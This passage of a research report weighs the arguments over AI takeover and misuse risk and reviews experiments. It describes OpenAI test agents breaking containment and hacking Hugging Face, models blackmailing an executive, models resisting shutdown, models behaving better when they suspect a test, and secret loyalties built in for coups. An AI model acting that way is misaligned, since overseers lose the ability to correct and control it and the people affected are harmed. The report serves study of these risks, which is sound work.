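The best evidence for her criticism comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) arranges them into a timeline. An OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission on 26 May and didn't shut anything down. Monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, three days before the break-in began, and found one last version of the models still running on 29 July. Nguyen and colleagues see a series of ordinary safeguard failures and no evidence that the agents were beyond control.

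This is a strong case against OpenAI, because a company that carries on after several warnings can't reasonably call the result unforeseeable. But it is a much weaker case that the agents themselves were nothing to worry about, since a company can be negligent and its agents can still be dangerous.

Specifying limits is also harder than the film suggests. Russell's point about objectives applies to limits, since a list of forbidden actions leaves out whatever its writer didn't think of. A system may also break a stated limit, as Claude's cheating in training showed. Developers can't write a rule into a model's weights, so they have to train the model to respect the limit, which may not work, or put a barrier around the model.

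A barrier that a model can't get through works whatever the model's goals are. Khlaaf is probably right that better barriers would have been enough in July 2026. But we can't infer from OpenAI's carelessness whether they will be enough for much more capable agents.

### What is wrong with the word "rogue"

In the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli thinks companies use humanlike language about AI to hide flaws that people designed into their systems. When the Hugging Face story broke, she was on holiday with a young relative who had got onto the hotel Wi-Fi and started playing *Roblox* before she had put down her things. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment or attained superintelligence, and Navaroli thinks it is just as absurd to say so of AI agents. She cites the Associated Press's warning to journalists: "Artificial intelligence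 systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The agency wants them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's very popular account of the attack featured secret AI civilisations and agents that became "giddy with excitement" or died trying. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) reprints a response from the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who says that agents are software and can't feel, want or die. He thinks saying otherwise distracts people from lax security, leads them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. A column in The Korea Times, *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), notes that OpenAI's investigation found reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication, and attributed none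 of this to emotion or mortality.

Some critics also suspect a commercial motive. Khlaaf says talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look unstoppable. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that the company is implicitly saying its technology is powerful and worth a large investment.

Seth is right about giddiness and death, since nothing in the agents' behaviour shows that they felt anything. But the word "want" is harder to give up. Seth compares an agent following its code to water running down a slope. Such comparisons miss a difference that the psychologist William James pointed out in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet and Romeo moves towards Juliet, but a card in front of the magnet stops the filings, while Romeo climbs a wall or goes round it. The OpenAI agents behaved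 more like Romeo. When one approach failed, they tried others that led to the same result, and "they were trying to get a good score" predicts this far better than a description of their code would. People say that a chess program wants to take a bishop for the same reason, without thinking it has feelings.

Even Navaroli needs this kind of language for her comparison. She says the child had "a ton of motivation", and the motivation explains why the child looked for a password at all.

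A company should be no less responsible for its product if the product has goals, contrary to the argument about blame. Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does, even if the keeper was careful. Employers are often liable for what their employees do at work, even though employees are clearly agents. Nguyen and colleagues worry that investigators who start with the model's behaviour will give the company a defence. That could happen, but it would be a mistake about responsibility, and investigators can avoid it without denying that the agents pursued goals.

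The commercial motive is also plausible, but a company can exaggerate a story that is true. The publicity has also hurt OpenAI, which now faces inquiries from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

A better complaint about the word "rogue" is that it covers too much. A March 2026 commentary in Fortune said rogue AI was "no longer hypothetical". Its examples included an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails and ignored her repeated orders to stop, and another that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The first agent may have understood the order and rejected it, or it may simply have failed to act on it. "Rogue" is used for both, but only rejecting the order would be a sign of rebellion.

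People can also reject the word "rogue" and still worry about AI agents. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for clickbait. He then describes an agent that invented human identities to get malicious code into a public software project, and reports researchers' calls to slow AI development.

### Normal accidents

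The sociologist Charles Perrow studied disasters involving machines that had no intentions. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some technologies are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that small faults combine in unforeseen ways and spread before operators understand them. He called such accidents "normal" because these systems will produce them sooner or later, even under perfect management.

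The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the Hugging Face attack and is fairly optimistic. It argues that an accident that does little damage and is easy to understand helps people prepare for worse ones, as happened after the Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988. Perrow was less optimistic and wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning some technologies. The commentary replies that society may prefer the accidents to a redesign, and that failures teach people how to prevent more of them. That is sensible as long as every accident leaves people able to learn from it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

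Perrow's theory is also an awkward fit for Khlaaf's argument, because an attack that basic engineering could have prevented was not bound to happen, and so was not a normal accident. OpenAI's timeline supports Khlaaf. It resembles the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* more than Three Mile Island. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA had grown used to a known fault because earlier flights had survived it. The software developer Simon Willison passes on a warning that AI companies are making the same mistake by relaxing their precautions a little each time an unreliable model happens to behave safely.

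### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the most complete version of the historical argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they clarify that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

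Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs depends on delay. Before a new ability changes the economy, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. A criminal can use it straight away. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in a May 2026 essay, and their argument about danger relies instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of jobs but thinks AI's unexpected abilities may justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies can sell. They reply that such restrictions are costly and would not last. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, and AI has no equivalent material.

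The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, disputes six of their claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The most important for this report is the claim that control is enough without alignment. Alignment means changing the model so that it is less likely to do harm, whereas control means restricting and monitoring it from outside. Whether models have goals of their own hardly matters if control is enough, but otherwise someone has to get those goals right.

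In their September 2026 essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Khlaaf that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't think security for AI agents is a solved problem. They argue that people will be able to control more capable agents only by investing in research, usable tools and changes in how companies work. They still expect extra work on control to achieve more than extra work on alignment.

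They also admit that they paid too little attention to what could go wrong while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills such as hacking. These concessions are large because control works only if someone applies it, and the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection against an agent still inside its developer's laboratory.

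But Kapoor and Narayanan also count the incidents as support for their continuity hypothesis, which holds that AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents hid their actions badly, and people discovered them while they were still far from causing serious harm. This is reasonable evidence, but it comes from a biased sample, because people can only examine the agents they catch. Fernandez Macias says OpenAI took more than two months to discover what its agents had been doing, and did so largely by accident. Still, serious harm would be harder to miss than a hidden message, so its absence supports the hypothesis.

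### Which disagreements are about words

Someone could change their mind about whether agents have "agency", whether they went "rogue" or whether AI is "normal" and still expect AI systems to do the same things. For example, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that AI able to automate large parts of most human jobs would be highly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor already call electricity normal, so they could accept that AI will automate that much work and still call it normal.

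Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes judging control by whether the people responsible can prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions in time. This test doesn't require settling the debate over whether AI agents obey or rebel.

Other disagreements do lead to different predictions.

| What to observe | If agents only serve the tasks people set | If training gives agents aims of their own |
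|---|---|---|
| Behaviour across unrelated tasks | Unwanted aims change or disappear with the task | Some aims persist where they don't help with the task |
| Refusals | They vary with chance and wording | They stay consistent, even when refusing lowers the score |
| Response to a clear order to stop | Agents stop once they register the order | Some agents resist when stopping would frustrate their aims |

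The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the first row, because the agents were still working on the test. The third row needs careful experiments, since an agent may also resist an order so it can complete its assigned task. It would then be pursuing a goal it was given rather than one of its own, but the resistance would be just as serious a problem for the person giving the order.

If Khlaaf is right, companies that apply basic security should see few serious incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to last only if control methods improve as fast as the agents do. If serious incidents returned at careful companies, that would be evidence against relying on control. It wouldn't show that the agents had goals of their own, because a more capable agent could get through the same security while pursuing a goal it had been given.

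The second row implies, oddly, that an agent whose behavior counted against Fernandez Macias's view would also be much safer to run. He reports refusals that came and went from run to run, which fits his view. An agent that refused every time to join an attack, whatever the effect on its score, would be good evidence that he is wrong and that AI systems can have values that conflict with their tasks.

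## The argument that misuse, concentrated power and gradual dependence matter more

An AI agent that follows every instruction can still cause a catastrophe if the person instructing it wants one. Many people who doubt that AI systems will revolt worry about this, and some think AI could kill most of humanity or leave it permanently powerless. They expect the harm to come from people who use AI to hurt others, a small group that uses it to seize power, or institutions that gradually stop needing people.

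Researchers classify these dangers in several ways, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds the categories fairly subjective. One scheme it lists separates "decisive" risks, which would include a coup, from "accumulative" ones, which would include a slow loss of influence.

### People who use AI to do harm

In 1993, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo but caused no known infections. Two years later, it released the nerve agent sarin on the city's subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had money and trained scientists, and it wanted to kill far more. People who consider misuse the greater risk conclude that the incompetence of would-be mass murderers has partly protected the world, and that AI could remove this protection by giving expert help to anyone who asks.

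In a misuse scenario, someone who already wants to do harm gets skills or labour from an AI system, the attack works, and the damage spreads faster than anyone can contain it. The AI system needs no aim of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system that works exactly as intended.

Any of these steps can fail. The model may refuse, the attacker may be unable to get materials, and defenders can use AI too. Causing extinction would be even harder. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt. Very few attackers want to kill everyone, including themselves. So it is easier to see how misuse could kill millions of people than how it could end humanity.

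### Why obedient AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Elite troops refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and enough of them can stop him by refusing to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this obstacle. If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup. The paper argues that this could happen in an established democracy.

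One way AI could help concentrate power is by letting a head of state replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Each replacement would leave one fewer person who might refuse an order to arrest the opposition.

The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its products. An army might buy the company's systems, test them and find nothing wrong, then put them in charge of its robots. If those systems helped build their successors, they could pass those loyalties on.

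A few executives or officials might also have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. They could use it to gain influence until they were strong enough to take over.

More reliable obedience makes all of this worse. If Fernandez Macias is right that current AI agents can't truly refuse a task, they couldn't stop a coup by refusing orders, as people did in Moscow.

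Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders without training them to resist being shut down. A military robot that declined to fire on a parliament would be overruling its commander, but it could still let its operators switch it off, which makes its refusal less like a rebellion. The harder problem is who decides which orders are unlawful. A leader who controlled that decision could make the robots fire by declaring the attack legal.

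The argument also assumes that the leader can control the AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect him to fail if the systems were superhuman. He would then have dismissed his generals and given an army to systems that didn't share his goals. Progress in making AI systems obey therefore reduces the danger of a takeover, but it makes the systems more useful to anyone planning a coup.

### How institutions could stop needing people

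*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting it or any AI disobeying. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function, and that AI could end that need.

Workers can bargain because employers need them, and companies make things people want because people have wages to spend. If AI could do most jobs more cheaply than people, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would make up a shrinking share of income, so companies would earn more by selling to one another and to the owners of AI. A strike would no longer stop production, and a boycott by people with little money would hardly matter.

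Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives people some influence even between elections. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems did the work of police officers and civil servants, a government would lose much less by ignoring the public. Something similar may already happen in some oil-rich states, which can raise money without taxing their people much and are often less accountable to them, although political scientists dispute how strong the connection is.

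Culture has also depended on people to create stories, beliefs and customs and pass them on. A custom that ruined everyone who followed it would tend to lose its followers. But if AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and kept them company for much of the day, ideas that made people's lives worse could still spread because they held people's attention or because other AI systems repeated them.

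Normally, people can use one of these areas to correct trouble in another. For example, voters who lose their jobs can demand a tax on AI profits. But the companies earning those profits can pay for lobbying and use AI to argue against the tax, and a government may fear that the tax would drive the companies abroad. People can lose their influence this way even if nobody involved wants them to.

One objection is that children and pensioners don't work, yet governments look after them. People might similarly live on dividends or public payments and keep control through their votes. Kulveit and his co-authors could reply that today's pensioners live in states that still need working-age citizens, and that shares are worth little if courts won't enforce the owner's rights. No country has tested whether democracy would last if the state could do without nearly everyone's labour.

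Well-behaved AI systems might also warn people about what was happening, which would help but might not be enough. An AI adviser could correctly tell every company that replacing all its workers would be bad for society, but a company that held back alone could still lose money. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* similarly says that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve problems caused by competition or the replacement of human labour.

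Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to AI doesn't by itself mean permanent disempowerment. People may still have the right to make the final decision, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. Kulveit and his co-authors explain well why people might lose influence, but it is less clear why they could never get it back.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

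In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) compared 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons, read what the others said, and can then revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

For each risk they claimed to know about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which 125 of the experts claimed to know about.

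| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

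AI pursuing its own goals ranks higher by its chance of causing a catastrophe than by its average severity. That chance is close to that of power centralisation and higher than that of false information. False information can still have a higher average severity because the average also counts moderate harm, which may be much more likely.

These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12.1% to 24.8%.

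Saeri and colleagues also asked every expert to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%). AI pursuing its own goals was again outside the top five. This gives some support to people who put misuse and concentrated power first.

But the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned AI systems, malicious people and malfunctions. "Power centralisation" includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting a coup.

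The top level of the scale is also very broad. It covers anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A financial crash that killed nobody could therefore count the same as human extinction, so the ranking doesn't show which risk is most likely to end humanity. Carlsmith's fourth premise required ten times as much financial damage as this level does, and he treated even that as a long way from the end of human control.

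Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of its probability by 2030 of only 0.01% to 0.35%.

### Whether the experts were rating the same thing

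Some participants objected to the idea that AI has goals. One said it has none of its own and blamed the harm on human values that models absorb. Another thought no AI tool was advanced enough yet to create its own goals, except perhaps in private testing at the big companies.

A third participant replied that this idea of agency was too human, and gave the example of a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database, apparently as a step towards something its user had asked for. The participant saw the deletion as the AI's goal, which conflicted with a human goal, and asked people to imagine the same thing happening to an aviation authority's passenger records.

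If a goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, one deletion isn't enough to show that the agent had a goal of deleting data. It may have made a mistake, or it may have deleted the data while pursuing an assigned task, as the office agent did when it cancelled the lift inspections. Still, the participant was right that the damage doesn't depend on whether people call it a goal.

The wording may have affected the ranking. The study's definition of this risk covered AI behaviour that conflicts with human values in general, including reward hacking, but the risk's title mentioned AI "pursuing its own goals". Someone who thought AI had no goals might have rated the risk low while still expecting many of the accidents the definition covered.

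### How a race connects the dangers

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China to build AI more capable than people would create three dangers. Either country could be overtaken, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of AI altogether.

The prospect of concentrated power starts the race to build superintelligent AI. If the first country to build it could dominate the world, each government has reason to fear that another will get there first. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme would develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues say that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American efforts to get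 there first could help create that race.

An AI race between countries could make war more likely. Governments might give AI systems more military decisions and have less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the launch of nuclear weapons. Commanders could rely too heavily on their systems' advice, and an enemy could try to manipulate those systems. It is also much harder to measure a rival's AI capabilities than to count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win.

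Some experts also fear that AI could find a country's hidden nuclear submarines, leaving the country unable to retaliate after a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, even if the AI were superintelligent. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack even if the fear was unfounded.

The same pressure could lead both countries to neglect safety, so a race that began because people feared one another could end in an AI takeover. The winning government might discover that it couldn't control its own system, which, as Rendall and colleagues put it, "might itself become the hierarch".

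### The reply from people who fear a takeover

People who fear a takeover can accept most of this and still think misaligned AI is the greatest danger. Carlsmith noted that an AI system seeking power might fail because it lacked factories, laboratories or human help. If companies and governments already depended on AI, they would have given it access to all of these. A coup could give it that access more quickly. If the instrumental convergence argument is right, and an unintended goal gives a capable system reasons to gain power, the system would have a much better opportunity in a society that had gradually stopped supervising its machines.

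They can also object that the Delphi ranking covers only the years to 2030. One participant expected many fairly limited agents to cause smaller kinds of economic and social damage by then, rather than one superintelligent system to cause a disaster. Someone with that view could still expect much worse from more capable systems in the 2040s. The experts also gave their final ratings before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

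This is a good reason not to treat the ranking as permanent, but it doesn't show that misalignment will move to the top. More capable AI would also be more useful to terrorists and dictators. The order depends largely on whether developers get better at making AI systems do what people intend as quickly as the systems become more capable. If they do, the main danger will be what people tell the systems to do. Otherwise, even someone with good intentions could lose control of them.

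These dangers are also connected, which complicates any plan to deal with just one of them. Putting the most capable AI in a single, heavily guarded project might keep it away from terrorists and reduce the pressure to race, but it would also give the people running the project the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

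## Experiments on whether AI models hold aims they were not given

Unlike misuse, an AI takeover or rebellion requires models that have aims of their own. Researchers have started looking for such aims in real models.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish between an AI model's capability, meaning what it can do, and its propensity, meaning what it tends to do without instructions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that either can occur without the other. A model might try to prevent a shutdown without knowing which commands would work, or know the commands but use them only when someone asks.

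Bengio and colleagues say that people would lose control of an AI system only if it had the necessary capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully and an opportunity to do so. A customer service chatbot has much less opportunity than an agent that can rent computers and run code on them. In February 2026, the group reported that models had shown simple versions of these capabilities in laboratories but usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to tell whether the tendencies of current models would develop into something that threatened human control.

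Their judgement about capability has become outdated faster than their judgement about propensity. They described agents that reliably failed on longer tasks, and five months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Propensity remains hard to measure because an experimenter has to put the model in some situation, and that situation may itself suggest to the model what to do.

### Narrow training with broad effects

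*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that training can produce broad tendencies nobody intended. The researchers gave finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a little extra training (fine-tuning) on examples of an assistant responding to requests with code that contained security holes. Afterwards, the models gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world.

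*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It did not appear when the examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as teaching material. The teaching comparison is especially informative because that code was also insecure, but its context implied something different about the assistant. Someone who sells faulty locks without telling the customers is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but showing a class a faulty lock doesn't suggest that about a teacher. The result fits Amodei's idea that training selects a character. It also resembles goal misgeneralisation, since the models learned something much broader than how to write bad code.

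The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the models are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's 20% rate came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test on GPT-4o and 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They wrote the beginnings of 240 sentences, had each model complete each sentence three times, and used another AI model to score the results. Any fine-tuning can weaken some good behaviour, so they trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, and measured the difference. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on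 secure code completed it with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

GPT-4o showed the effect again, but most of the open models did not show it consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each open model twice from different random starting conditions. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned both times, while three others did so once. Those two models each have more than 200 billion weights, and larger models generally showed a stronger effect.

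In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by the eighth of 40 training steps, and its other answers got worse only after that. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore regard the problem as an avoidable result of too much training. This is encouraging for companies that check for it, but the link with model size is a concern because the most capable models also tend to be large.

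Code may be one of the weaker triggers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, each narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sport. Each model answered 168 prompts about other subjects eight times. The medical and sports models each gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, and the finance model did so 35% of the time. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to about 41% after training on risky financial data.

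Models given different training data misbehave in only partly similar ways. If the extra training had uncovered one hidden aim that was already there, they should misbehave in much the same way whatever the data. The finance and sports models also became more likely to give bad answers that the medical model had written, so the three had something in common. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. It also reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects behavior so widely.

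Some of the lower rates may mean very little. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers using different AI judges and cut-off points, and the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular artistic tastes, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on texts about excrement, 4.5% did. Almost any kind of unusual training could therefore produce a rate of 5% or 6%, though rates of 27% to 41% are much harder to explain that way.

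But a goal has to steer behaviour reliably, and a model that answers badly a third of the time still answers normally the rest of the time. These tests also covered only the models' answers to questions, not whether they worked towards anything. They show that training can accidentally give a model an unpleasant character, but not that it can give a model an aim that it pursues.

### Consistent preferences

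If a model did have aims, its choices between possible futures should be consistent with each other. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 possible outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

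They then looked for a single set of values that would explain a model's choices. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for some inconsistency, and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the two values into a probability. With no gap, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If the gap equals the combined spread in the denominator, it should choose x about 84% of the time. If a model's preferences are inconsistent, no set of values will fit its choices well.

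Larger models fitted better. They also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models' choices were circular less than 1% of the time. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

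Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. The researchers inferred these preferences from many separate comparisons, and asking the model about them directly may produce a denial. Larger models' choices also showed more opposition to having their values changed, as Bostrom would predict. But they tended to choose against outcomes in which they gained power by force, which counts against the idea that more capable models will naturally favour a takeover.

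Nobody chose these preferences, so in one sense they are what pessimists have been predicting. But a model can have consistent preferences without acting on them, just as a film critic can rank 500 films without trying to get any of them made. Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured rankings, and they say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. The museum question is closer to a decision, although the model only has to name a painting.

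More capable models also had more similar values, probably because they learned from much of the same text. Values learned this way are no less real, just as two sisters' values are no less real for their shared upbringing. But the similarity leaves open whether the models' answers reflect something that guides their behavior or reproduce a pattern in how people write about such choices.

### Staged conflicts at work

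In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies as agents with access to a fictional firm's email. In the main version, Anthropic instructed the agent to promote American industry. The agent then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal.

Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The goal in this version came from the instructions, so blackmail could have been a ruthless way of doing the job. Anthropic also tried versions in which the agent faced replacement without any conflict over goals, and some models still resorted to blackmail, which is better evidence of an aim that nobody had assigned.

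Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, think experiments like this repeat mistakes from the 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and people took this as proof that she could combine words creatively, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly giving Nim cues, and that Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs asking for an orange.

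In the blackmail experiment, the story plays the role of those cues. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scene blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. A model trained on many thrillers may recognise what usually happens next when a character finds a secret like that. Summerfield and colleagues compare models to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells you little about how he behaves at home.

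They also suggest running a harmless version of an experiment alongside the alarming one. For example, a model might be told to recommend one dessert, then learn that another is better, and go back and forth between them. If it goes back and forth in the same way between finishing a task and shutting down, the inconsistency may come from the conflicting instructions rather than anything special about shutdown. Many studies have not included this kind of comparison.

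They do not think scheming AI is impossible or even unlikely in the future, and they praise the insecure-code study for carefully testing when its effect appeared. Their criticism seems right about how likely models are to misbehave. The blackmail experiment shows that models can think of blackmail and carry it out in a simulation, but its high rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in an ordinary office.

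In one version of the experiment, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested.

This could mean that models behave better when they suspect a test, in which case safety tests make them look safer than they are. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise test prompts, so the problem would be getting worse. But Anthropic sorted these runs by what the model said, rather than randomly assigning which ones would seem real. A model that is already playing a desperate employee may be more likely both to say the scene is real and to decide to blackmail. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

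### Whether models resist being switched off

Researchers have studied shutdown resistance more thoroughly than blackmail. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, giving each model a simple task and triggering a shutdown before it had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. One did so in 97% of trials under a set of instructions that explicitly told it not to.

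Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on whether models allowed shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an order to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. It is hard to see why a wish to survive would depend on where the order appeared.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines one such experiment more closely. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve maths problems and submit the answers. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next problem would shut it down. Google DeepMind ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times and counted a run as compliant only if the model went ahead with the request immediately, so saving its work first counted as a failure.

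| Version | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
| A clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the same clear wording, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a drive to survive. In many of the failed runs, Gemini's reasoning also suggested that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

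With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3%. A company that ran the agent a million times could still see up to about 3,000 failures. Google DeepMind also warns that resistance might come back in a slightly different setting. In its tests, the clearer instructions from Schlatter and colleagues improved compliance but didn't bring it to 100%.

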